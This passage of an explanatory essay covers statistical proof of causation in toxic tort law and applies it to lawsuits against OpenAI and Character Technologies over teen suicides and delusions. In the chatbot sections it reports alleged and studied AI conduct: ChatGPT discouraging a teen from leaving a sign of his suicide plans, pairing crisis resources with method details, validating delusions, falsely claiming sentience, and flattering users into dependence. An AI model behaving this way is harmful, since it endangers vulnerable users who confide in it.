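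The calculation that gave 67% would face the same objection, because it depends on a guess about how many people invent reports. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a prosecutor multiplied invented probabilities to argue that a random couple had only a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of two robbers. The California Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It calculated that, even if the figure were right, there could be about a 42% chance that a second couple in the area also matched. *Trial by Mathematics* confirms that calculation, which assumes that about 12 million couples might have committed the robbery.

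An expert who told the jury that the man's report was 67% likely to be true would also be giving an opinion on the man's honesty, which US courts generally leave to the jury. The expert can more safely give the rate and explain how he measured it. The jury can then consider the rate along with the man's testimony, his message to his friend and his medical records.

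## From a risk in a population to the cause of one injury

A claimant who proves what happened to him still has to prove that it caused his injury. In a toxic tort case, nobody sees the exposure lead to the illness, and other people get the same illness without the exposure.

*Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, 2021) attributes the difficulty to the fact that scientists mostly look for the effects of causes, such as what happens to people who take a cholesterol drug, while a court has to find the cause of an effect. In the paper's example, loosely based on a real lawsuit, a woman develops diabetes after taking Lipitor on and off for several years. She also has a high body-mass index, high blood pressure and a diabetic parent, and is at an age when diabetes is more common. A study of thousands of patients might show that Lipitor raises the risk of diabetes, but it could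 not show whether she would have avoided diabetes without the drug.

US courts consider general causation first. If the claimant can't show that the substance can cause his illness in anyone, the case ends. Otherwise, an expert considers what caused this claimant's illness, usually in the three steps that the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out in *Best v. Lowe's Home Centers* (2009). The expert establishes what illness the claimant has, "rules in" the causes that could have produced it, and rules out as many of them as possible.

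### Evidence about groups

The fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which many US judges consult, was published on December 31, 2025, according to the law firm Dechert. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) distinguishes the work of three kinds of scientist. Exposure scientists estimate how much of a substance entered people's bodies. Toxicologists study what a given dose does, mostly in animals and human cells, where they can control the dose. Epidemiologists compare illness in groups of people, but they cannot ethically expose anyone to a suspected poison, so they generally observe exposures that happened anyway.

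An epidemiologist who finds more illness among exposed people has found an association, which may have another explanation. If the workers at a chemical plant smoke more than their neighbours, they will have more lung cancer even if the chemicals are harmless. This is confounding, in which some other factor affects the illness and also differs between the groups. In 1965 the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal:

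| Consideration | What the scientist asks |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much more common is the illness among exposed people? |
| Consistency | Do studies of different populations agree? |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one illness or with many? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the illness? |
| Biological gradient | Does the risk rise with the dose? |
| Plausibility | Is there a biological mechanism that would explain it? |
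| Coherence | Does it fit what else scientists know about the illness? |
| Experiment | Does the illness become rarer when people remove the exposure? |
| Analogy | Do similar substances cause similar illnesses? |

Some courts have treated the list as a set of criteria, which Sanders and colleagues consider a misreading. An expert can't conclude that causation is proven because six of the nine are met. Only temporality is indispensable, since a cause has to come before its effect, as Höfler (2005) points out in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Specificity counts for much less, since smoking clearly causes lung cancer even though it also causes many other diseases.

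### Exposure and dose in *Ruffin v. BP*

A substance that is dangerous in one quantity may be harmless in another, so evidence of general causation has to address dose. Defendants often argue that the expert must give a number. The Fifth Circuit rejected that argument in a case about the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in May 2025 and again on May 27, 2026, when it withdrew its earlier opinion and issued a new one.

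Floyd Ruffin spent five months cleaning up the Louisiana shore after the BP oil spill and was diagnosed with prostate cancer five years later. His expert, an epidemiologist, blamed polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons (PAHs), more than 200 compounds found in crude oil and many other substances. BP wanted a rule requiring experts to identify the smallest dose that can cause the illness. In *Ruffin v. BP Exploration & Production*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) refused to adopt that rule. An expert must show that the chemical can cause the disease at "exposure levels that a human could realistically have experienced", but can do so with a range of doses or with studies of people in exposed occupations.

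Ruffin lost anyway, because his expert's evidence did not match his case. The expert conceded that only one PAH, benzo(a)pyrene, was probably a proven carcinogen, and neither he nor Ruffin said that Ruffin had been in contact with it. The evidence linking benzo(a)pyrene to prostate cancer was also thin. A chemical analysis of the oil might have helped show that Ruffin had been in contact with benzo(a)pyrene, but it would not have strengthened the evidence linking the chemical to prostate cancer.

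The defence firm Faegre Drinker had criticised the 2025 opinion for looking at general causation in isolation. Its *Fifth Circuit Clouds Threshold Dose Analysis in Ruffin v. BP* (2025) argues that the minimum harmful dose matters to both general and specific causation, because the claimant's own exposure must have exceeded it. That is right but incomplete, because even if nobody has worked out the minimum, a claimant may be able to show that his exposure resembled that of workers who fell ill.

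### Ruling causes in and out for one patient

Differential etiology is the process of finding the cause of one patient's illness. Courts often call it "differential diagnosis", a medical term for working out which illness a patient has. Sanders and colleagues think this confusion has made judges too trusting of differential etiology. Doctors diagnose illnesses every day, and when they get one wrong, the treatment usually fails and they think again. But they seldom need to know what caused a cancer to treat it, and an expert who gives a court the wrong cause may never find out.

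The Fifth Circuit's other recent oil spill case shows how the method can go wrong. Matthew Williams worked on the clean-up in 2010 and was diagnosed in 2020 with chronic pansinusitis, a lasting inflammation of the sinuses that affects between 5% and 12% of people by some estimates. Judge Higginbotham (2025) recounts in *Williams v. BP Expl & Prod* that one of Williams's experts listed six theories of what causes the condition, then dismissed them all in one sentence because Williams had no significant medical problems before the spill. The expert did not discuss where Williams had lived or worked in the years after the spill. The court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the expert's opinion.

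A second expert estimated Williams's exposure and calculated a risk one-hundredth of the level that the US Environmental Protection Agency considers acceptable. He agreed that even 100 times the exposure would probably not have harmed anyone. He had also mistakenly doubled the benzene concentrations and called his client "Mr. Vincent" six times. The court excluded his opinion on specific causation too, which left Williams with no evidence of it.

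Even a careful expert can't eliminate every cause but one, because illnesses often have no known cause. Suppose that of 100 illnesses among exposed patients, the exposure caused 20, smoking caused 30, and the other 50 have no known cause. If a patient never smoked, the expert can rule out smoking. That leaves 70 illnesses, of which the exposure caused 20, so the probability that it caused this patient's illness rises from 20% to 29%, though an unknown cause is still more likely. Sanders and colleagues complain that courts too often treat this process of elimination as a deduction when it is a statistical inference.

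Sometimes a test can settle what caused a person's injury. In *Bowen v. E.I. du Pont de Nemours* (2005), a child's family blamed her birth defects on a fungicide her mother had been exposed to during pregnancy. The family's experts had ruled out a genetic cause, but the court allowed a genetic test, which found a mutation in a gene called CHD7. Every person known to have that mutation had a syndrome involving such defects. One of the family's experts still argued that the fungicide and the mutation had somehow acted together, and the trial court excluded his testimony.

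### The doubling rule

When no test can identify the cause, lawyers often turn to the relative risk (RR), the rate of illness among exposed people divided by the rate among unexposed people. Suppose that 20 of every 10,000 unexposed people fall ill. Among 10,000 exposed people, the number is 20 × RR. If the groups are otherwise alike, 20 of these would have fallen ill anyway, and the rest are the excess. The excess as a share of all the illnesses in the exposed group is

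(20 × RR − 20) / (20 × RR) = 1 − 1/RR

The 20 cancels out, so the result does not depend on how common the illness is. Many experts treat this share as the probability of causation, the chance that an exposed and injured person would have avoided the injury without the exposure.

| RR | Ill among 10,000 exposed people | Excess | 1 − 1/RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 30 | 10 | 33% |
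| 2 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 67% |
| 10 | 200 | 180 | 90% |

Under the preponderance standard, the claimant needs a probability of causation above 50%, which requires an RR above 2. Ruffin's expert put the increase in risk at 1.5 to 2 times. Even if the court had accepted everything he said about PAHs, the formula would have put the probability that they caused Ruffin's injury at no more than 50%.

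Some courts have let claimants win with the rule. Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*, a post on a blog that usually takes the defence side, quotes *Cook v. United States* (1982), about a nerve disorder that followed swine flu vaccinations. The court said that an RR above 2 would satisfy the claimant's burden of proof, provided it came from people who fell ill a similar time after vaccination.

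Defendants saw that they could use the rule too. The manual's first edition, in 1994, explained how to adapt an RR to the "50% plus" standard, and Tortini recalls that defence lawyers quickly used the passage to argue that claimants needed an RR above 2. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit applied such a requirement to families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. But in 2002 it reversed a ruling that people living near the Hanford nuclear site had to show a dose of radiation that doubled their risk.

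New Jersey's Supreme Court took a middle course in *Landrigan v. Celotex* (1992), a case about asbestos and colon cancer. It treated an RR of 2 as one piece of evidence among others, so a claimant with a lower figure could still win if his expert ruled out other causes. For example, at an RR of 1.5, the exposure accounts for 10 of every 30 illnesses among exposed people. If smoking accounts for 12 of the other 20, a claimant who never smoked is among the remaining 18, and the exposure accounts for 10 of those, or 56%. This calculation fails if the substance mainly harms smokers, so the expert has to check that it harms non-smokers as much as smokers.

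### What the excess leaves out

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in 1988 that the excess can be smaller than the number of people the exposure harmed. In the second row of the table, 30 of 10,000 exposed people fall ill during a study, compared with 20 of 10,000 unexposed people, so the excess is 10. But the exposure may also have brought the illness forward for some of the 20 exposed people who would have fallen ill anyway. If it did so for 10 of them, it contributed to 20 of the 30 illnesses, or 67%. If it did so for all 20, it contributed to all 30 illnesses.

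*Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* distinguishes excess cases from etiologic cases. An excess case is someone who would not have had the disease by the end of the study without the exposure. An etiologic case is anyone whose disease the exposure helped to cause at the time it occurred. Every excess case is also etiologic, but a man who developed the disease at 55 because of the exposure, and would otherwise have developed it at 70, may be etiologic without being part of the excess.

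The law generally treats those 15 years as an injury, although it may award less than it would to someone who would otherwise never have fallen ill. So the answer depends on how the claimant defines his injury. If he says he would never have had the disease, the 33% is relevant. If he says he would not have had it at 55, the probability may be much higher, but the court can't work out how much higher from the RR. Greenland (1999) writes in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* that equating the excess fraction with the probability of causation without qualification is one of the most common errors among expert witnesses, and that the error has entered precedents and legislation.

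Tortini replies that such objections may be true in principle, but the claimant has the burden of proving that they apply to him. Where there is serious evidence about the timing of a disease, epidemiologists can study the relevant subgroup and calculate its RR. This is a reasonable argument about who should lose when nobody knows the cause, but it does not answer the scientific point. *Causal models in epidemiology* explains that, without strong assumptions about the biology, researchers can't identify the people whose illness came early. A court that dismisses a claim because the RR is 1.5 should therefore say that the claimant has not proved causation, rather than that scientific evidence shows a 67% chance that the exposure was harmless to him.

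### Bounds on the probability of causation

There is uncertainty even if we ignore timing and ask only who would have stayed well. The exposure might protect some people while it harms others, as a drug can prevent one patient's heart attack and bring on another's. The two effects partly cancel in the totals. All three rows below produce the same data, with 30 illnesses among 10,000 exposed people and 20 among 10,000 unexposed people:

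| Ill with or without the exposure | Ill only because of the exposure | Well only because of the exposure | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 of 30, or 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 of 30, or 67% |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 30 of 30, or 100% |

If there is no confounding, the probability of causation is at least 1 − 1/RR, and for a rare illness it may be as high as 1. Here it could be anywhere from one third to 1, and Tian and Pearl (2013) prove in *Probabilities of Causation* that data of this kind can't narrow the range further. The lower bound is the exact answer if we also assume that the exposure never protects anyone, which they call monotonicity and epidemiologists call "no prevention". This assumption is much more plausible for asbestos than for a medicine.

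If there is no confounding, an RR above 2 is therefore enough to show that causation is more likely than not, but it isn't necessary. Tian and Pearl call the courts' use of the threshold conservative. *Epidemiological evidence in proof of specific causation* also concludes that an RR above 2 isn't necessary, except under restrictive biological assumptions.

Confounding can make even the lower bound wrong. If exposed workers also smoke more, smoking accounts for some of the excess risk, and the RR overstates the claimant's case. Confounding can also hide a cause. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over a Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients who received the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 who did not. That gives a probability of causation of only 12.5%, so the manufacturer seems unlikely to be held liable. But in a survey of 2,000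 patients who made their own choice, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who did not.

According to the trial, 1.4% of patients die without the drug, so 28 of the 2,000 would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 non-users who died account for all of them. Both users who died would therefore have lived without the drug, and the probability that it killed Mr. A is 100%. This happened because terminally ill patients avoided the drug. Tian and Pearl contrived the numbers to produce such a clear result, which holds only if the trial and the survey drew on the same population. Still, a claimant who has only a trial with discouraging results should ask whether anyone has data on patients who chose for themselves whether to take the drug.

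### An average and a susceptible person

The RR for a whole population may describe nobody in it. Suppose that 1,000 of every 10,000 people carry a gene that makes them sensitive to a chemical:

| Group | Ill without exposure | Ill with exposure | RR | 1 − 1/RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 carriers | 2 | 12 | 6 | 83% |
| 9,000 others | 18 | 18 | 1 | 0% |
| Everyone | 20 | 30 | 1.5 | 33% |

A court that used the figure for everyone would reject the claims of carriers, even though the chemical had injured most of them. At an average RR of 3, it could make the opposite mistake and compensate people whom the chemical had not affected. The average can even make an exposure that harms some people look protective. In an example from *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (2025), the exposure raises the risk from 10% to 40% in one group and lowers it from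 80% to 10% in another. If the groups are the same size, the overall risk falls from 45% to 25%. Yet for an exposed and injured member of the first group, the probability of causation is at least 75%.

*Stratified Analysis of 'Probabilities of Causation'* (2012) divides people by characteristics such as age or sex, calculates bounds on the probability of causation within each group, and then combines them. This can give a narrower range than a single calculation for everyone. An expert can use only characteristics that the researchers recorded, and each division leaves fewer cases in each group, which makes the estimates less certain.

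Genetic evidence can help either side. A gene may make a person more sensitive to a chemical, or it may cause the disease on its own. Tortini's *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (2026) criticises the new manual for neglecting a third possibility, that a gene makes a person vulnerable to the body's own ordinary chemistry. The post cites an August 2025 Illinois trial over the heartburn drug Zantac, in which a person with colorectal cancer had not taken a test for a relevant mutation and the jury found for the manufacturer.

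### Signature diseases and common ones

The problem nearly disappears when a disease has only one cause. The manual calls such a disease a signature disease and gives the example of asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs by asbestos. Sanders and colleagues treat mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, the same way, because its link to asbestos is so strong that the diagnosis leaves no doubt about the cause.

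Tortini disputes this. Some people inherit mutations, such as those in the BAP1 gene, that raise their risk of mesothelioma, and many recent patients had little or no contact with asbestos. Even asbestosis can look like other lung scarring, so the parties may dispute the diagnosis instead of the cause. The manual's other example is a vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers took DES, a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Doctors knew of that cancer before they prescribed DES in pregnancy, so DES can't be its only cause.

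These objections matter less where the exposure was heavy. Even when a disease has several possible causes, the answer can be clear, since the formula gives 98% at an RR of 50. The objections matter more for a patient with slight exposure, because an RR measured in shipyard workers who breathed asbestos for 30 years does not apply to somebody who once repaired a ceiling.

Williams's sinus condition is at the other extreme. If 8% of people have it anyway, about 800 of 10,000 clean-up workers would have it without any oil spill. Even if the oil caused 200 more cases, it would account for only one in five, and no one could tell which ones by examining the workers' sinuses.

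### When nobody can prove the individual cause

A signature disease shows which substance caused the injury, but may not show who supplied it. Judith Sindell's mother took DES while pregnant with her, and Sindell later developed a tumour. About 200 companies had made the drug using much the same formula, and after so many years she could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let her sue the makers of a substantial share of the DES sold. Each would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved it could not have made the pills. If her loss was $1 million, a company with 20% of the market would owe $200,000. Across thousands of cases, each company would pay for roughly as much injury as it had caused.

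Market-share liability works only if the products were equally dangerous, since otherwise a company's sales are a poor guide to the harm it did. Many courts have refused to apply it to asbestos for this reason, because some asbestos products released far more fibre than others. Some states reject it even for DES. The California court held in 1988 that each company owes only its own share, so a woman who can sue companies with only 70% of the market recovers only 70% of her loss. She must also still prove that DES caused her illness, because the doctrine only relieves her of proving which company made the drug.

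The loss-of-chance doctrine can apply when negligence reduces someone's chance of avoiding a harm they would probably have suffered anyway. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), doctors failed to diagnose a man's lung cancer promptly, and the delay reduced his chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis, so his family would get nothing under the usual rule. The Washington Supreme Court let the case go ahead. Courts that accept the doctrine often treat the lost chance as the injury and award that percentage of the full damages, which here would be 14%.

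Most American courts that allow claims for a lost chance confine them to medical negligence. A patient goes to a doctor to improve his chances, but a factory's neighbours have no such arrangement with it. If courts extended the doctrine to every exposure, anyone whose risk had risen slightly could bring a claim. England's highest court rejected it even against a doctor in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a delay had cut a man's chance of a cure from 42% to 25%.

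Proportional recovery would go further and pay every exposed patient according to the probability of causation, much as the statistician's solution in the previous section pays every claimant who reports a dangerous dose. At an RR of 1.5, the exposure causes 10 of 30 illnesses, but under the all-or-nothing rule the company pays for none of the 30. At an RR of 3, the exposure causes 40 of 60 illnesses, and the company pays for all 60. If it instead paid a third of each loss in the first case and two-thirds in the second, it would pay the equivalent of 10 and 40 full losses, which matches the number of illnesses the exposure caused.

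Some of the money would still go to people whom the company had not injured, and the payments would be only as reliable as the RR. If 1 − 1/RR is only a lower bound, the company would pay too little. Sanders and colleagues note that most courts have resisted the idea. In their example, a claimant whose risk rose by 25% recovers 25% of her damages. But an RR of 1.25 gives a 20% probability of causation, so a court would have to decide which figure to use.

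Proportional payment has had more success outside the ordinary courts. A compensation scheme for British nuclear workers with cancer pays part of the award when the probability that their work caused the cancer is at least 20%, and the full award when it is at least 50%. In 2006 the House of Lords applied proportional payment to mesothelioma, holding that where several employers had exposed a worker to asbestos, each should pay only for its share of the risk. Parliament reversed the decision for mesothelioma within months, because many of the employers no longer existed and dying workers would have gone without those employers' shares.

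### Exposure histories and chat logs

The doubling rule assumes the exposure happened. When the exposure is also uncertain, *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) multiplies the probability of causation by the probability that the person was exposed, given that he fell ill. At an RR of 3 and a 70% probability of exposure, this gives 67% × 70%, or 47%, so a claimant who seemed to have a good case loses.

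Someone in Ruffin's position has to reconstruct his exposure years later from job records and memory. Ruffin recalled oil splashing his face, a fall into the water and the smell of fumes, none of which establishes the dose. A chat log is far more exact because it preserves the words of the exchange and usually the time. For the man with liver damage, it could raise the probability that he received the dangerous advice from 70% to nearly 100%. But it can't show how many tablets he swallowed, which is the exposure relevant to his injury.

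## Applying causation rules to chatbot injuries

Unlike the man with liver damage, families who sue a chatbot company over a suicide or a delusion often have a record of what the chatbot wrote, but they have difficulty proving that its words caused the harm. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that causation will be the central issue in negligence and wrongful death claims and that the results will depend heavily on the facts of each case.

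### The ChatGPT Product Liability Cases

San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve suits against OpenAI from several counties on February 3, 2026. One judge now handles their shared questions in a proceeding known as JCCP 5431, but each claimant must still prove their own injury. By December 1, there were 33 suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

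The petition that led to the order describes eight of the suits, all about GPT-4o. Five concern deaths by suicide. The other three concern people who survived and say ChatGPT gave them delusions and, in two cases, suicidal thoughts. All eight allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly, failed to warn of its dangers and was negligent. Four also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. The petition also alleges general causation, claiming that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users".

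To decide whether a defect caused a death, a jury has to picture the same events without that defect, which is not the same as picturing a world without ChatGPT. Each theory therefore has its own comparison:

| What the claimants allege | What the jury has to picture instead | How OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT did not stop dangerous conversations | It ends the conversation or brings in a person | The user would have gone on alone or used another source |
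| Flattery, memory and a human manner made users dependent | A plainer chatbot with the same knowledge | The user was in crisis before he became attached to it |
| OpenAI gave no adequate warning | The user or his parents know of the danger | They would have allowed the same use |
| OpenAI rushed its safety tests | Longer tests before the release in May 2024 | Longer tests would have missed the fault |
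| ChatGPT aided a suicide | It gives no help or encouragement | The user had already decided and knew what he needed to know |

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. In December, The San Francisco Focal still described this as a central legal question. If OpenAI wins this argument, the strict product liability claims would fail, but the negligence claims would remain, and they require the same proof of causation.

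### What the log in *Raine* can prove

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, who had died that April at 16. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was spending nearly four hours a day on it by March 2025.

The complaint relies heavily on counts. Adam allegedly mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for dangerous content, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April.

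If these figures are right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have known Adam was in danger, but they are weaker evidence of causation. ChatGPT often writes more than its users do, and an answer that gives the number of a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. Flagged messages may have increased because ChatGPT made Adam worse, or because he confided in it more as he got worse for other reasons.

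A jury can learn more from a single exchange than from totals. According to the complaint, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and try to stop him, and ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. If this happened, it may be the most important causal evidence in the case, because Adam was then considering something that might have saved him.

OpenAI relied on the same log when it answered in November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's position that a full reading of the log shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. He had also told ChatGPT that he had suffered recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. The complaint itself quotes him as saying he had felt suicidal since he was about 11.

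Those earlier thoughts are evidence of another cause, but they do not rule out ChatGPT as an additional one. US law generally holds a wrongdoer liable even if the victim was unusually vulnerable, so a company that worsens an existing illness is responsible for the worsening. Suicidal thoughts also do not make a death inevitable. Owens, Horrocks and House (2002), in *Fatal and non-fatal repetition of self-harm*, reviewed 90 studies of people who had harmed themselves and found that between 0.5% and 2% died by suicide within a year. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Adam would probably have died that spring anyway just because he was already at risk. But the same figure doesn't let his parents infer that he would have lived without ChatGPT, since some people at risk die without ever having used a chatbot.

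OpenAI's count of safety messages has much the same weakness as the Raines' counts. If ChatGPT gave 100 referrals to help, each in reply to a different one of the 377 flagged messages, the other 277 received no referral. The count also omits what else the replies contained. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to detailed information about methods, and a jury could reasonably think that the information undid the benefit of the referral.

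*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also argues that Adam's misuse of the platform caused his actions. Asianet Newsable adds that OpenAI cited terms of service that barred under-18s and discussion of self-harm and told users they relied on ChatGPT at their own risk.

In a California product case, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. That will be hard for OpenAI to show. It has said that it trained its models from early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions, so it plainly expected some users to ask for them. The age limit also poses a problem for the company. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory recorded Adam's age as 16, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that state attorneys general are attacking the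 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app.

Both sides can quote selectively from thousands of messages. In a statement copied in the AI Incident Database, OpenAI accused the Raines of using "selective portions" of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. That December, it said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. A fairer way to use the log would be to have clinicians classify every reply as helpful, neutral or harmful without knowing which side is paying them.

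Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says that he had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If so, OpenAI can't point to an earlier illness as it does in *Raine*, although a teenager can hide distress from his family.

The Habib suit alleges that ChatGPT raised dark philosophical ideas without prompting, after Mathias mentioned a book about the emperor Marcus Aurelius. His father told KQED, in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Who introduced each idea matters more than the count. If the log shows that ChatGPT repeatedly introduced ideas that Mathias later adopted, that is evidence that the chatbot influenced the boy.

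In another suit, the plaintiff's earlier illness is part of the claim. According to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them. He has to separate the harm ChatGPT did from the course his illness would have taken without it, but he does not have to prove that a chatbot can make a healthy person ill. Medical records from his earlier episodes may help him make that separation.

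### *Garcia* and the social-media verdict

Megan Garcia's earlier lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, might have tested these arguments. She sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her claims about the app's design and warnings to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the judge also rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and Mondaq points out that the court never reached the merits. The judge had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling is not evidence that the chatbot caused Sewell's death, and neither is the settlement.

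The most similar case to have reached a verdict concerned social media. A 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. sued in Los Angeles, in another coordinated California proceeding, alleging that Instagram and YouTube had addicted her as a child and damaged her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl ruled on general and specific causation separately. Under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), a California judge must exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation or on material that does not reasonably support them, but may not choose between competing opinions. Kuhl allowed most of the claimants' experts on general causation to testify. In November 2025 she also refused to end K.G.M.'s case before trial, because a jury could find that features such as endless scrolling had harmed her independently of other users' posts.

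At the trial, Meta blamed K.G.M.'s difficult home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. The jury had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm. California's standard instruction defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. The factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause.

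On March 25, 2026, the jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to Google. This split does not mean there was a 70% chance that Instagram caused the harm. Google said it would appeal.

The verdict helps the ChatGPT claimants in one respect. A California jury accepted that a product's design had contributed to a young person's mental illness, even though she had other troubles and no expert could measure each cause's share. She did not have to show that social media had doubled her risk, a threshold some courts have drawn from epidemiology. But the jury decided one case on evidence about two social media apps, and its verdict does not bind other courts. K.G.M. was also alive to describe what had happened to her, and her case did not involve a death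 by suicide.

### Studies of chatbots and mental health

The largest published figures on users in distress come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

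The figures prove that people in danger regularly use OpenAI's product, which matters for foreseeability. But OpenAI did not compare its users with similar people who use no chatbot, so the figures don't show whether the product endangers its users. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million users would die this way in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The number of suits, 33, therefore can't establish an increased risk.

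Controlled experiments are better at showing cause and effect, but none has measured the injuries in these suits. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or in one of two voices, and to discuss different kinds of topic, for four weeks. People who chose to use it more were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not randomise the amount of use, so lonelier people may have chosen to use it more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment could not show whether using one is worse than not using one.

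Other experiments have found both benefits and harms. Heinz and colleagues (2025) gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to Therabot, a chatbot the team had built for treatment, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about 51% on average. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people. Those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. The Therabot results are weak evidence about GPT-4o, a general-purpose product without clinical supervision. The flattery experiments support one step in the claimants' argument, that a chatbot can strengthen a belief, but greater certainty about a personal conflict is very different from psychosis.

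The case report *"You're Not Crazy"* (Pierre et al., 2025) describes a 26-year-old patient with no history of psychosis who came to believe she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. In the chat logs, the chatbot validated this belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking a prescribed stimulant, and either could have contributed.

Larger collections of cases can show how the harm might develop, but not how often it occurs. Olsen and colleagues (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use may have had harmful consequences, most often by strengthening delusions. The true number could be higher, since doctors seldom asked about chatbots, or lower, since a doctor's suspicion is not proof. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages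 from the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Chatbots falsely presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. The researchers chose these people because they reported harm, so the study cannot show how many others received similar messages and stayed well.

Tests with invented users measure what chatbots write to people in trouble. Researchers led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Fortune (2025) reports that all three regularly refused to answer the six most dangerous questions, but that their answers to slightly less direct ones varied. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, in which an invented user became steadily more delusional. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the model never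 suggested help or otherwise stepped in.

The gap between the two results fits OpenAI's admission that its safeguards weaken in long exchanges. Both studies measure a propensity of the software, but neither involved real users, so they can't show how the answers affect a person's health.

### Confounding and the study that nobody has done

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) reports a survey of 20,847 adults in which those who used AI every day had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey measured both at the same time, so AI use may have led to depression or the reverse. Even if AI caused the whole difference, the probability that it caused a particular daily user's depression would be at most about 23% under the formula from the previous section.

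People in distress may seek out a chatbot because it is free, private and awake at night. That alone can produce an alarming RR. In the following example, half of the people in distress use a chatbot heavily, but only a tenth of everyone else does, and the chatbot has no effect on anyone:

| Group | People | Crises in a year | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users in distress | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |
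| Other heavy users | 9,000 | 9 | 10 |
| All heavy users | 14,000 | 109 | 78 |
| Non-users in distress | 5,000 | 100 | 200 |
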